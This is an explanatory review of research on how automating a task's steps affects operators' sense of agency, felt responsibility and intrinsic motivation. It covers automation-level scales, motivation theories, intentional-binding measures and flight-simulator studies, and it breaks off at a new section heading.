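# How much a system can automate before its users stop feeling responsible and motivated

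## What does the question ask, and what do its terms mean?

Automation is the use of a machine to do part or all of a task that a person does, or could do. Usually the machine does some of the steps and a person does the rest. For example, when another plane appears on an aircraft's flight path, software can detect the conflict, pick a new heading that avoids it and set that heading in the autopilot. The pilot then presses a button to engage the command, and the aircraft turns. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this as one of four settings in a flight simulator they built. In two of the others the person did more, and in the remaining one the person only watched.

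In one sense the pilot turned the aircraft, because without the press it would have flown straight on. But the pilot chose neither the direction of the turn nor its size. We can ask separately whether the pilot feels that they made the turn, would feel to blame if it went wrong, or would still find the work interesting at the hundredth press. The question is how much of a task a machine can take over before those feelings fade.

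*Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes equipment that monitors and controls an aircraft but shows the crew little of what it is doing, which cuts them off from the moment-to-moment flying. Some pilots complain that it reduces them to a "button pusher".

Designers have reasons beyond pilots' pride to care whether users feel in control. Users of ordinary software want to feel in charge of it, and Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, cite Shneiderman and Plaisant's well-known rule that designers should support that feeling. There may also be a safety reason. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action* describes researchers' proposal that losing the feeling of control is one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which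 people have difficulty noticing a failure and taking over after the system has been doing the work. According to *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, people's ability to see themselves as agents plays a key part in moral and legal responsibility and probably helps to motivate them. These are reasons to investigate, but they don't establish that a pilot who feels less in control flies any worse.

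### Feelings and facts

Limerick and colleagues use *sense of agency* to mean the experience of controlling one's own body and the external environment. Automation mostly concerns control of the environment. The experience comes in degrees and has two layers. The feeling of agency is a low-level, unreflective sense of doing something, and the judgement of agency is the explicit conclusion "I did that". The two can differ, which is one reason researchers who ask people for ratings often add an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between one's own voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than it is.

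Being the agent of a movement is different from being the one whose body moves. Berberian and colleagues illustrate this with Penfield's observations of conscious patients whose motor cortex he stimulated electrically. The patients made complex movements that looked voluntary, but they reported that they had not done them and that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them. Psychologists of agency call the experience that the moving body is one's own a "sense of ownership". The term is easy to confuse with *psychological ownership*, which is the unrelated feeling that a piece of work, such as a flight plan or a written report, is one's own.

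*Felt responsibility* is how far a person feels that an outcome is theirs to answer for. Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, define experienced responsibility as the degree to which someone "feels personally accountable and responsible" for the results of their work. "Accountable" describes a feeling there, whereas *accountability* ordinarily means that other people require an explanation or an answer from someone, whatever that person feels.

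*Causal responsibility* is also a fact. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the term for the actual human contribution to an outcome and distinguish it from role responsibility, the duties for which an operator is accountable. An operator can have role responsibility but little causal responsibility. The organisation may assign a duty without the authority to carry it out, or the operator may have the authority but be unable to see enough of what the system is doing to use it. Even an operator with full power to override may make very little difference to the outcome because of chance events in the machine or its surroundings.

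Putting a number on causal responsibility is harder than it looks. One existing measure, which Douer and Meyer discuss, looks back at a single event and gives each agent a responsibility of

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes one would have to make to the situation before that agent's choice decided the outcome. The pilot's press scores 1. N is zero, since without the press there is no turn. Now suppose that the software engages the heading by itself after ten seconds unless the pilot objects. Pressing early then decides nothing about whether the aircraft turns. One would first have to remove the automatic engagement, so N is 1 and the score falls to a half.

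Douer and Meyer object that a designer instead needs the average human contribution over all future events, and they base their measure of it on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. By this measure, a pilot who engages every proposal, good or bad, contributes nothing, because anyone who knows what the software proposed already knows what the aircraft will do. The same press can therefore count as the whole contribution or none of it, depending on the measure. A manufacturer who promises that the human "remains responsible" has said little without specifying which measure applies.

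The last term, *intrinsic motivation*, means doing a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself, with no need for pay or pressure.

An accident shows how much these can differ. Say the software proposes a bad heading, the pilot engages it, and two aircraft pass much too close. Investigators will question the pilot, whose duty it was to check the heading, so the pilot is fully accountable. If the pilot had no independent way to check it, the pilot's causal contribution may have been close to zero. Douer and Meyer note that the law can still hold a person fully responsible in this position, and they repeat a term for people who take the blame for a system they could not control, "moral crumple zones". The pilot's feelings follow neither the law nor the causal facts. Someone who felt hardly any control over the turn may lie awake for weeks thinking about the passengers, while a colleague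 blames the software. Either of them may love flying. Whoever drew up the original route may think of it as "my flight plan" but feel no ownership of the amended version.

### Counting how much the machine does

"How much is automated" sounds like a quantity, and there are two rather different ways to count it. One goes by steps.

The best-known scale comes from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance. Such vehicles suit supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for the machine, monitors it and steps in when needed. Their scale has ten levels, which later researchers usually give in roughly this form:

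| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | A veto |
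| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Waiting to hear |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person | Nothing |

The pilot with the button sits at level 5. The top four levels differ mainly in what the person gets to know, and hardly at all in how much work the machine does. The scale therefore only ranks the levels, and the gap between 4 and 5 need not match the gap between 8 and 9 in anything a person would feel. Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels. Critics also object that a single line from manual to automatic builds in the assumption that any gain for the machine must be a loss of control for the person.

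Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage a little or a lot, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of one number. A NASA presentation merges the four stages into two for simplicity and gives an example from air traffic. In the first stage, working out what is going on, a display with little automation shows all the nearby aircraft, and a more automated one shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. In the second, deciding and acting, a highly automated system orders the pilot to climb. A cockpit could have a highly selective display and still leave the whole decision to the crew.

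Berberian and colleagues' simulator illustrates counting by steps. The task has four steps: detect the conflict, decide on a heading, set the heading with a scroll wheel, and press the button to engage it. The software always does the first, and in the least automated setting the person does the other three. In successive settings, the software also takes over the decision, then the scroll wheel, then the button. It therefore does one, two, three or four of the four steps, but the steps are hardly equal. Losing the choice of where an aircraft should go is different from no longer turning a wheel. Even the setting named "full operator control" is a quarter automated on this count, and a researcher who split the decision into "which side?" and "how far?" would get different fractions from the same machine.

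Steps are of little use for driving a car with lane-keeping assistance, or for moving a cursor that drifts helpfully towards its target. No step changes hands there. Engineers distinguish trading control, where person and machine take turns, from sharing it, where both work on the same movement at once. In shared control the natural count is the share of the movement that the system corrects. A simple version blends the two inputs:

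movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × system's input,

with α between 0 (fully manual) and 1 (fully automatic). If the driver steers 30 degrees to the left, the system computes 10, and α is 0.75, the wheels turn 15 degrees. Berberian and colleagues describe a video game set up along similar lines, in which the player has 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the authority over a semi-automatic robot.

α is the system's share of the authority, and the correction the driver meets is α multiplied by the difference between the system's steering angle and the driver's. When both angles are 10 degrees, the wheels turn 10 degrees whatever α is, and the driver cannot tell from the movement that the system had three quarters of the authority. A skilled driver and a poor one can therefore get quite different amounts of help from the same system at the same setting. The cockpit and steering measures cannot be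 converted into each other, so "half automated" in a cockpit study is not the same condition as "half automated" in a steering study.

### Two theories of motivation at work

Self-determination theory is the more general of the two, and *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) credits it with shaping research on work motivation. According to the theory, intrinsic motivation depends on three psychological needs: autonomy, the experience of acting by choice rather than under outside pressure; competence, the experience of being effective at what one does; and relatedness, a meaningful connection with other people.

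"Autonomy" here means having a choice about how the work is done, not doing it by hand. A pilot who chooses to use the autopilot for the cruise, and can take back control, keeps their autonomy despite giving up much of the work, while a pilot whose airline forbids switching it off loses some, even if both spend the flight in exactly the same way. Automation is more likely to reduce competence, because when a machine takes over the skilled part of a job, the person has fewer chances to be good at something, and unused skills decay. But software that removes fiddly data entry, or brings a task that was too hard within reach, can make the person more effective. Relatedness could also rise or fall, depending on whether people spend the hours saved with colleagues and passengers or alone with a screen.

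The theory also recognizes motivation that falls between enjoying a task and doing it purely for the pay. For example, someone may find monitoring dull but do it carefully because safe flights matter to them. This motivation is extrinsic, since the goal lies outside the activity, but the person has made the goal their own. Much work with machines was never very interesting, so automating it can destroy little intrinsic motivation. In such work, the motivation to protect may be the kind that comes from caring about the goal.

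Hackman and Oldham's job characteristics model is narrower, and it puts responsibility at the centre. People become motivated from within, they argue, when they learn (knowledge of results) that they personally (experienced responsibility) have done well at a task they care about (experienced meaningfulness). If any of these three psychological states is missing, motivation suffers. The states depend on five features of the job. Skill variety, task identity (doing a whole piece of work from beginning to end) and task significance (its effect on other people) make work meaningful. Feedback from the job gives knowledge of results. Experienced responsibility depends on autonomy, meaning freedom and discretion in scheduling the work and choosing the procedures. The more an outcome depends on a worker's own efforts and decisions, rather than on the boss's instructions or a manual, the more responsible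 the worker should feel. By the same reasoning, workers should feel less responsible when software dictates the heading.

Hackman and Oldham combine the five features, which workers rate from 1 to 7, into a motivating potential score:

score = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback.

Some invented ratings show how the score behaves. If a pilot's job rates 6 for variety, 5 for identity, 7 for significance, and 5 each for autonomy and feedback, the first three ratings average 6 and the score is 6 × 5 × 5 = 150. If the system then automates everything except the button, significance stays at 7 because the passengers are still aboard, and feedback may rise to 6 because a clear message reports every resolved conflict. But variety falls to 2, identity to 3 and autonomy to 2, so the score drops to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48. If the system instead automates the data entry and leaves the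 pilot to plan the whole route, with 5 for variety, 6 for identity, 7 for significance, and 6 each for autonomy and feedback, the score rises to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. Because autonomy multiplies everything else, high feedback and significance cannot make up for losing nearly all of it.

Hackman and Oldham found support for the model among 658 employees in 62 jobs, but a later review found only weak support for its claims about job satisfaction and intrinsic motivation, so the numbers warrant some caution. Hackman and Oldham also expected people with little desire for personal growth at work to care less about any of this. Such people might be content to press the button.

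The two theories differ on how responsibility relates to motivation. For Hackman and Oldham, felt responsibility is one of the causes of motivation, so a machine that weakens it should weaken motivation too, however pleasant the job remains. Self-determination theory has no separate need for responsibility, so a pilot could stop enjoying the work while feeling as answerable as ever for the people on board, or could enjoy it thoroughly and feel that the software is to blame for whatever happens. In the job characteristics model, the reward is the satisfaction of having done well, whereas intrinsic motivation in the strict sense comes from the activity itself, and a task can offer either one without the other.

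## How are these feelings measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Researchers usually measure how much control someone feels by asking them. After a task, the person moves a slider between "no control" and "full control", or says how far they agree with a statement. *Sense of Agency and User Experience* (Bergström, Knibbe and colleagues, 2022) used three such items with a simple shooting game. Players rated the degree of control they felt, whether they felt in control of the movements, and how much it felt as if their own press or tap made the spaceship shoot. These items measure slightly different things, since a player can be certain of having fired the shot and still feel that the game was out of their control.

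Asking people about their feelings addresses exactly what the researcher wants to know. But Haggard (2026) points out in *Sense of Agency* that the question can be bizarre. Someone alone in a room who presses a key and hears a beep has no reason to wonder who caused the beep. This objection is weaker for automation, where some of the credit could really belong to the machine.

A more serious worry is that people may work out what the experimenter hopes to hear. Someone who has just tried four versions of an autopilot, each doing more than the last, can easily guess how the experimenter expects the ratings to change. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises this problem, as well as the possibility that reflecting on an experience changes it.

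People's ratings can also be factually wrong. Berberian and colleagues describe an experiment in which people came across the word "deer" in a seemingly unrelated task, then typed letters at random for five minutes without seeing the screen. The experimenter pretended to extract words from the typing and asked the participants how far they felt they had authored each one. They had typed none of the words, but they rated "deer" higher than the rest. So the feeling people report is partly an inference from the clues they have, including success. In the semi-automatic robot game, players' ratings of control depended on both how much authority they had and how well the task had gone. A system that improves the result could therefore lead users to rate their control higher even though they have less of it.

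### The clock and the beep

Intentional binding is a way to measure people's feeling of control without asking them about it. Haggard and two colleagues introduced the method in 2002, using a clock that Benjamin Libet had designed for timing mental events. A hand sweeps round a small dial on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds (ms). The person presses a key whenever they like, and a beep follows 250 ms later. They then report where the hand was pointing when they pressed the key or, in separate trials, when they heard the beep. People misjudge both times slightly, and would do so even if the press and the beep were unrelated, so researchers measure each error both when the two are linked and when they are not.

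Coyle, Moore and colleagues brought the method into the study of computer interfaces in *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (2012). They compared pressing a button on a keypad with tapping one's own forearm, where a contact microphone picked up the tap. The table gives the average errors for the 18 people they analysed. An error is the reported time minus the true time, so a positive number means the event seemed to come late.

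| What the person timed | Situation | Error with the button | Error with the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own action | No beep follows | −4.10 ms | 3.43 ms |
| Own action | A beep follows | 2.71 ms | 33.08 ms |
| Beep | It comes by itself | 16.46 ms | 14.28 ms |
| Beep | Own action caused it | −19.64 ms | −65.54 ms |

Action binding is how much later the action seems when it has an effect. For the button, that is

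2.71 − (−4.10) = 6.81 ms.

Outcome binding is how much earlier the beep seems when the person caused it:

16.46 − (−19.64) = 36.11 ms (the last digit reflects rounding in the table).

Total binding is the sum of the two:

6.81 + 36.11 = 42.92 ms.

In effect, the gap between press and beep shrank by about 43 ms. The same calculation for the skin gives about 30 ms and 80 ms, or 109 ms in total.

The dial was 100 pixels across, so 43 ms corresponds to only about five pixels at its rim. The standard deviation between people was 67 ms. Researchers need many repetitions to detect an effect this small. Comparing just two kinds of input took 320 trials and about 70 minutes per person.

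Fifteen of the 18 people showed more binding with the skin than with the button. Bergström and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 people and found similar results, with 96 ms of binding for the skin and 54 ms for the button. They also tested a laptop touchpad, which people tap just as they tap an arm, and found only 41 ms. The difference between tapping and pressing therefore can't explain the result.

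Coyle and colleagues conclude that people feel more agency when they use their skin as the input device. That follows only if binding, the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its result, tracks agency. People feel a tap on their own arm in both the finger and the arm, and the extra touch might make the tap and beep seem closer together in time without changing the feeling of control. Neither experiment checked for this by having somebody else do the tapping.

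The clock is also impractical for tasks such as flying a plane, because people can't watch it and do the task at the same time. In interval estimation, the simpler method, people say how long the gap between action and effect seemed. Coyle and colleagues used it for their experiment on assisted pointing, where participants had to look at targets. It takes one measurement per condition instead of four. But Coyle and colleagues consider it less robust, and it doesn't show whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome has shifted.

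Interval estimates are also easy to misread. In an online experiment reported in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026), people held down a key for as long as they thought an interval had lasted. They reproduced 600 ms as 740 ms on average, and 1,000 ms as 820 ms. Their estimates drifted towards the middle of the range, as estimates of time generally do. Anyone who took an underestimate as a sign of agency would have to conclude that these people felt in control at the longer delay but not at the shorter one.

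In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) insist that binding is a difference between conditions. The estimated interval must be shorter for an active press than for a suitable baseline, such as a passive press. To show that something changes binding, researchers must therefore show that this difference itself changes. The paper criticises the claim that people feel less agency over distant effects. In one of the studies behind that claim, binding differed between near and far by about 11 ms on a computer and about 1 ms in a realistic setting, and the researchers had not tested that difference.

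Studies of automation likewise need a passive-press baseline at each level of automation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that at a low level people judge the gap after a passive press to be 500 ms and the gap after their own press to be 440 ms, and that at a high level they judge the gaps to be 540 ms and 480 ms. Binding, the difference between the two estimates, is 60 ms at both levels. Without the baselines, researchers would see only that the estimate for people's own presses had risen by 40 ms. They could mistake this for a loss of agency, when the task may simply have become duller and made every interval seem longer.

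### Is it agency that binding measures?

Critics think binding comes from perceiving a cause and its effect, regardless of who the cause is. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) tested this in virtual reality in *Intentional binding without intentional action*. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves. In a follow-up, however, participants reported more agency over their own presses, a difference that did not appear in binding.

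Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that the drift towards the middle had hidden a real difference. To reduce the drift, they gave 26 people each interval length in a separate block. The average estimate was then 271 ms after the person's own press and 335 ms after the virtual hand's, which supports Haggard. They expected the difference to shrink when they returned to the mixed order used by Suzuki and colleagues, but they still found more binding for active presses. A direct replication also failed to reproduce Suzuki and colleagues' finding. These results strengthen the case that intention matters, but they leave that finding without a good explanation, because the mixed order was supposed to account for it.

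Kong and colleagues found contrary evidence. In their virtual-reality experiment, participants either pressed a key themselves or kept a finger passive while the experimenter pushed it down onto the key. Intervals seemed equally short in both cases, and shorter than when a light bulb appeared and then lit up without a key press.

Perhaps both sides are partly right. In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, people aged six and over judged a delay to be shorter when the experimenter caused the outcome than when the two events were unrelated, and shortest when they caused it themselves. A person's own action seems to strengthen an effect that causation already produces. However, *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, a critical review, calls the contribution of intention "rather small" when researchers find one at all.

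The largest body of evidence is a meta-analysis of 75 published studies that used the clock, *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency*, by Zhao, Dang and colleagues, including Haggard (2025). Both components of binding were stronger for more voluntary actions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that intention is irrelevant. Action binding was modest and outcome binding was large, but outcome binding also varied with the delay, how pleasant the outcome was and whether people saw or heard it. Outcome binding makes up 36 of the 43 ms in Coyle and colleagues' button condition, so most of that total comes from the component more open to other influences.

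The clock itself may also distort the results. Cao (2023) argues that people attend to different parts of the dial depending on whether they expect one event or two, and so read different positions for the same event. A model using only these shifts of attention could reproduce the binding effect.

This dispute matters more for automation than for most uses of the method. When a system takes over steps, it changes how far the person's press causes the outcome, how predictable the outcome is and where the person is looking. Both camps would therefore predict weaker binding in a highly automated cockpit. Such a result is decent evidence that the pilot perceives a looser link between press and effect, but not by itself evidence that the pilot feels less in control.

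Binding also reveals little about individuals, so the clock shouldn't be used to decide which of two operators feels more in control. A conference abstract titled *Intentional binding* found the expected pattern in two groups' averages, but 15 of 35 people in one group and 11 of 20 in the other had action or outcome binding in the wrong direction.

### When ratings and binding disagree

In two online experiments by Le and colleagues, binding and ratings moved in opposite directions, though they should rise and fall together if they reflect the same feeling. A circle grew on the screen, and people pressed a key to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red they lost the maximum. They did this alone or with "Bobby", an artificial partner shown as a smiling emoji, which could also stop the circle. The researchers programmed Bobby to step in on 30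 per cent of trials, and only when the circle was nearly full size. They analysed data from 123 people in the first experiment and 102 in the second, which added a condition where Bobby watched but could not act.

| Measure | Alone | Bobby watching | Bobby able to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated control (1–100), first experiment | 69 | – | 63 |
| Reproduced interval ÷ true interval, first experiment | 0.98 | – | 0.91 |
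| Rated control, second experiment | 72 | 70 | 62 |
| Reproduced interval ÷ true interval, second experiment | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

These figures come only from trials in which the person stopped the circle. People rated their control lower when Bobby could have stepped in, even though the action and its effect were the same. Yet they also perceived the interval between action and effect as shorter, which is usually interpreted as more agency. Le and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect how people consciously attribute responsibility, while binding reflects how strongly they represent the link between action and effect.

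The drop in the ratings is the firmer result. The statistical evidence that binding increased was weak in the first experiment, and in the second, binding did not differ reliably between an active Bobby and one who only watched. So the increase may have little to do with sharing the task. In another experiment, *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, 28 people shared a task with a human or a machine, and agency fell sharply on the interval-based measure when the partner was a servomotor. Ratings look more consistent. In three experiments in the thesis *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, people rated their control lower with a partner, whether they believed it was a human, a robotic avatar or a computer program.

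In another condition of the first experiment, people only watched the circle stop by itself, yet they still rated their control at 32 on the slider, on average. A rating of 32 evidently doesn't mean that someone feels about a third of full control, so the ratings are safer for comparing conditions than for finding the point at which people stop feeling in control.

After finding that the skin gives more binding than the button or the touchpad, Bergström and colleagues studied user experience by having 42 other people play the shooting game for three minutes with each device. The skin scored higher than the touchpad on all three control items, as binding would predict. But players rated their control almost 10 per cent higher with the button than with the skin on one item, and there was no reliable difference on the other two. Players also hit more targets with the button (96 per cent against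 92), and those with higher hit rates tended to report more control. They found the button easier to use and the skin more captivating. Because different people supplied the binding and the ratings, the study can't show whether the two go together within a person. Bergström and colleagues conclude that neither measure is enough alone.

Studies that took both questionnaire scores and temporal binding from the same people have mostly found no relation between them. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports none, in patients or in the comparison group. Shirai, Sugisaki and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile App–Based Tracking of Daily Explicit and Implicit Sense of Agency*, followed 100 adults in Japan for three months and found none in 13,391 pairs of measurements. Stable differences between people accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in questionnaire scores but only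 2 per cent of the variation in binding. Some of the variation in binding is surely noise, since each session had only two clock tasks and a laboratory would use dozens.

A more basic reason to expect disagreement is that binding concerns an action and an effect that follows within about a second, while people also control larger goals. In Haggard's example, someone who clicks a button on a travel website to organise a trip abroad controls the movement of their finger and, through it, more or less controls the trip. Few experiments have looked at control over the larger goal, which is the kind a pilot gives up when software picks the heading.

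### Motivation and responsibility

Researchers mostly measure intrinsic motivation with questionnaires about interest and enjoyment. The best known is the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, which comes from self-determination theory. People rate from 1 to 7 how true it is that, for example, an activity was fun or didn't hold their attention. Other items cover competence, choice, effort and pressure. Only the interest and enjoyment items measure intrinsic motivation, so averaging in the effort items makes someone who works hard at a dull task for a bonus look intrinsically motivated.

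Motivation can also be measured by watching what people do when they no longer have to do anything. Edward Deci made this method well known in the early 1970s with a construction puzzle. The experimenter leaves the room, where there are also magazines to read, and an observer times how long the person continues with the puzzle. Time spent voluntarily is harder to fake than a rating. But people may also persist because they failed and want to prove themselves, or stop a task they love because they are tired. If an automated assistant stays on during the free period, someone who continues may be enjoying the assistant rather than the task. The method also hardly suits a job such as monitoring a control room, because an experimenter can't make the work optional to see whether the operator continues.

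Workplace research depends on questionnaires. Hackman and Oldham's includes items on whether workers think better of themselves when they do the job well. These items measure satisfaction in having done well, not interest in the work itself.

Researchers usually measure felt responsibility with a single rating of how responsible the person feels for an outcome. Respondents may take "responsible" to mean causation, duty or blame, and the operator of an automated system can have a different answer for each. Ratings also depend on the format. If people have to divide 100 points between themselves and the machine, any points they give the machine reduce their own share, whereas separate scales let them hold both fully responsible.

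Some instruments also merge responsibility with control. Shirai and colleagues' daily score adds up three items: being in full control of what you do, planning your behaviour from beginning to end, and being completely responsible for everything that results from your actions. People answered the three almost identically, perhaps only because the statements are so general. Someone who accepts responsibility for their actions in the abstract could still disown a particular heading the software chose, and this kind of score would not detect that.

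The biggest limitation is how short the experiments are. Three minutes with a new device mostly capture a first impression, and Bergström and colleagues suspect that novelty explains some of the skin's appeal. Over months in a job, people get used to a system, lose skills they no longer use, see it fail a few times and find out who gets blamed. An hour-long experiment includes none of this, and its participants know they can go home afterwards. It can't show whether a drop in enjoyment would wear off in a week or lead someone to resign. The study in Japan did last for months, and the average questionnaire score fell by less than one point on a scale from 3 to 45, but it followed people through ordinary life, with no new system taking over their work.

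## Does the feeling of control shrink as a system takes over more steps?

The best-known evidence that the feeling of control shrinks as a system takes over more steps comes from a flight simulator experiment in which software took over choosing the heading, then operating the scroll wheel, then pressing the button. Berberian and colleagues recruited 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft. One screen showed the flight path and the surrounding traffic, and a touch screen beside it served as the autopilot. When another aircraft got in the way, a red circle appeared around it.

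Engaging a new heading switched on a green light and made a short sound. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants then estimated the delay between their press and the message, on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. They did nine trials in each of the four settings, three at each delay, with the settings in random order. After each block of nine, they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

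Each time the software took over more of the task, people rated their involvement lower and judged the delay to be longer, which under intentional binding indicates a weaker sense of agency. The effects were large. After excluding stable differences between people, the level of automation accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the ratings. It accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in the time estimates, after also excluding the effect of the delay itself.

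### Choosing the heading and pressing the button

In three of the four settings, people pressed the same button and timed the same gap, but their estimates depended on what had happened before the press, including who had picked the heading. This suggests that the sense of agency depends on more than performing the act that produces the effect. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing between alternatives and planning how to carry out the choice both contribute to it. Earlier theories had put more weight on comparing the intended outcome with the actual one afterwards.

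The simulator results suggest that people who only confirm an action, and could have stopped it, may still feel much less in control than people who chose the action. This matters because a confirmation button is an easy way to keep a human formally in control of everything that happens.

Experiments without automation also link agency to choice. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes one that varied how many actions people could choose from. Their sense of agency was strongest with the most options, weaker with a medium number and weakest with only one. In another, people felt less agency when someone ordered them to act than when they chose freely. The people giving the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves, so making the decision doesn't fully preserve the sense of agency when someone else carries out the action.

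Using much of today's software is close to giving orders. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied this with a small game in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*. Players pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost-shaped character moved that way and won or lost ten points. In one condition the players chose the direction with the arrow keys, and in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The researchers analysed data from 47 people.

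People mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and mostly judged that they hadn't when the computer picked it, whether they won or lost points. But choosing the direction had no detectable effect on their time estimates. In both conditions, they judged the gap between their key press and the voice to be relatively short, by about 42 ms, but not the gap between the voice and the movement. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response to their instruction, but not over the final outcome.

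That conclusion about the final outcome goes a little further than the data. The researchers statistically adjusted the errors for the length of the interval, which makes them average about zero across all the trials. If the average error for one gap is negative, the average for the other more or less has to be positive. The experiment therefore shows that people bound the first pair of events more closely than the second, but it is weaker evidence that either gap seemed short in absolute terms. Participants also never estimated the whole interval from their own key press to the character's movement, which is the closest equivalent to what people timed in the flight simulator.

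Both experiments found that people take less credit for an action when they didn't choose it, but the results differ on whether losing the choice also weakens binding. The first finding is therefore better supported, and designers are also more likely to care about it.

### Problems with the cockpit study

The experiment had only thirteen participants, but each of them went through all four settings, which makes comparisons between settings more precise. The participants weren't pilots, which may matter more than the small sample. A pilot who understands why the software prefers a certain heading, and would have picked the same one, might feel that the decision was partly theirs. Or years of flying by hand might make the loss of control more obvious. The experiment can't show which is more likely.

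Each participant also gave only one rating per setting, and may have chosen it by counting steps rather than by judging how much control they felt. Participants performed three, two, one or none of the steps, and the scale ran from 3 to 0, so anyone who simply counted their own steps would have answered 3, 2, 1, 0. Berberian and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings follow the facts, but point out that people's judgements of agency often don't when the situation is ambiguous. That is true, but this situation was hardly ambiguous, because the software did a fixed set of steps in each block and participants could see which ones.

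The time estimates are harder to explain away, but the fully automatic setting had no key press to time, so people judged the gap between the green light with its sound and the message. The last drop in agency therefore compares a person's own action with an outside signal. One would expect a difference between those in almost any binding experiment, even one without an autopilot. The other three settings don't have this problem, but they lack a passive-press baseline, so a duller wait could explain some of the longer estimates.

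Automation also had no reliable effect on the estimates at the shortest delay, 750 ms. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that suits the task. They compare this to how rats learn to avoid a food that made them ill, which they do best when the delay matches the time digestion normally takes. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The evidence from binding therefore comes from delays of a second and a half or more, which is longer than people wait for most software to respond.

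The agreement between the two measures is also less impressive than it looks. The correlation between each participant's ratings and time estimates across the four settings averaged −0.84. But each correlation rests on just four pairs of numbers, and almost any two measures that both get worse from one setting to the next will correlate strongly. Suppose someone's ratings fell evenly from 3 to 0, while their estimates were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9 seconds. The correlation would be −0.89, even though most of the change in the estimates comes at the last step. When Le and colleagues gave people an artificial partner that could act in their place, ratings and binding diverged, so the agreement in the cockpit may not extend to other kinds of automation.

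Finally, the software always took over the steps in the same order, so the experiment covered only four of the eight ways to divide three steps between a person and a machine. Nobody chose a heading and then let the software dial it in, although plenty of useful automation works like that. The study shows that turning the wheel matters to people when the software chooses the heading, but it can't show how much turning the wheel matters when they choose the heading themselves.

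### A prompt to press the key

A larger experiment avoids some of these problems. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, recruited 180 people through a university's student mailing list. Each person experienced only one level of automation, so they couldn't compare levels and had less chance to guess the hypothesis. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, a second pressed it after the computer alerted them, and for the third, the computer triggered the event by itself. A tone followed 1.25 to 2.25 seconds later, and participants reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice.

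On average, people who acted freely reproduced the delay 29 ms too short, those who acted on a prompt made it 31 ms too long, and those who watched the computer act made it 84 ms too long. The drop in agency from free to prompted action (60 ms) is about the same size as the drop from prompted action to watching (53 ms). Both drops are small compared with the standard deviations of people's estimates, which were roughly 370 to 410 ms.

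The first drop is more interesting because the people who received a prompt still did everything by hand and lost only the initiative. As in the cockpit, the feeling of control seems to depend on more than who presses the key. The second drop has the same flaw as the last step in the cockpit, because the third group had no action of their own to time.

Zanatto and colleagues also gave people either two or eight letters to remember during each trial. The number of letters made no difference to those who acted freely or those who only watched. Among people who acted on a prompt, the average error rose from 2 ms with two letters to 61 ms with eight, moving them from closer to the people who acted freely to closer to those who only watched. If remembering letters had just distorted people's sense of time, it should have done so in all three groups. So how much a given level of automation reduces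 the feeling of control may depend on what else the user has to do. An operator who answers prompts while doing other work may keep little of the feeling of control that answering them could provide.

A companion paper, *Human-machine sense of agency* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021), used the same three arrangements with shorter delays of 500 to 1,500 ms. Binding was again greatest with little automation and a light memory load. This makes it less likely that automation weakens binding only when a system responds slowly, though the effect of delay differed at each level of automation.

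The conference paper also recommends that a system give information or instructions about two seconds before the user has to intervene. The experiment doesn't support that figure, because it varied the delay between the key press and the tone, and participants could press whenever they liked after the warning. To find the best amount of notice, researchers would need to vary the time between the warning and the press.

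### Swarms and robot arms

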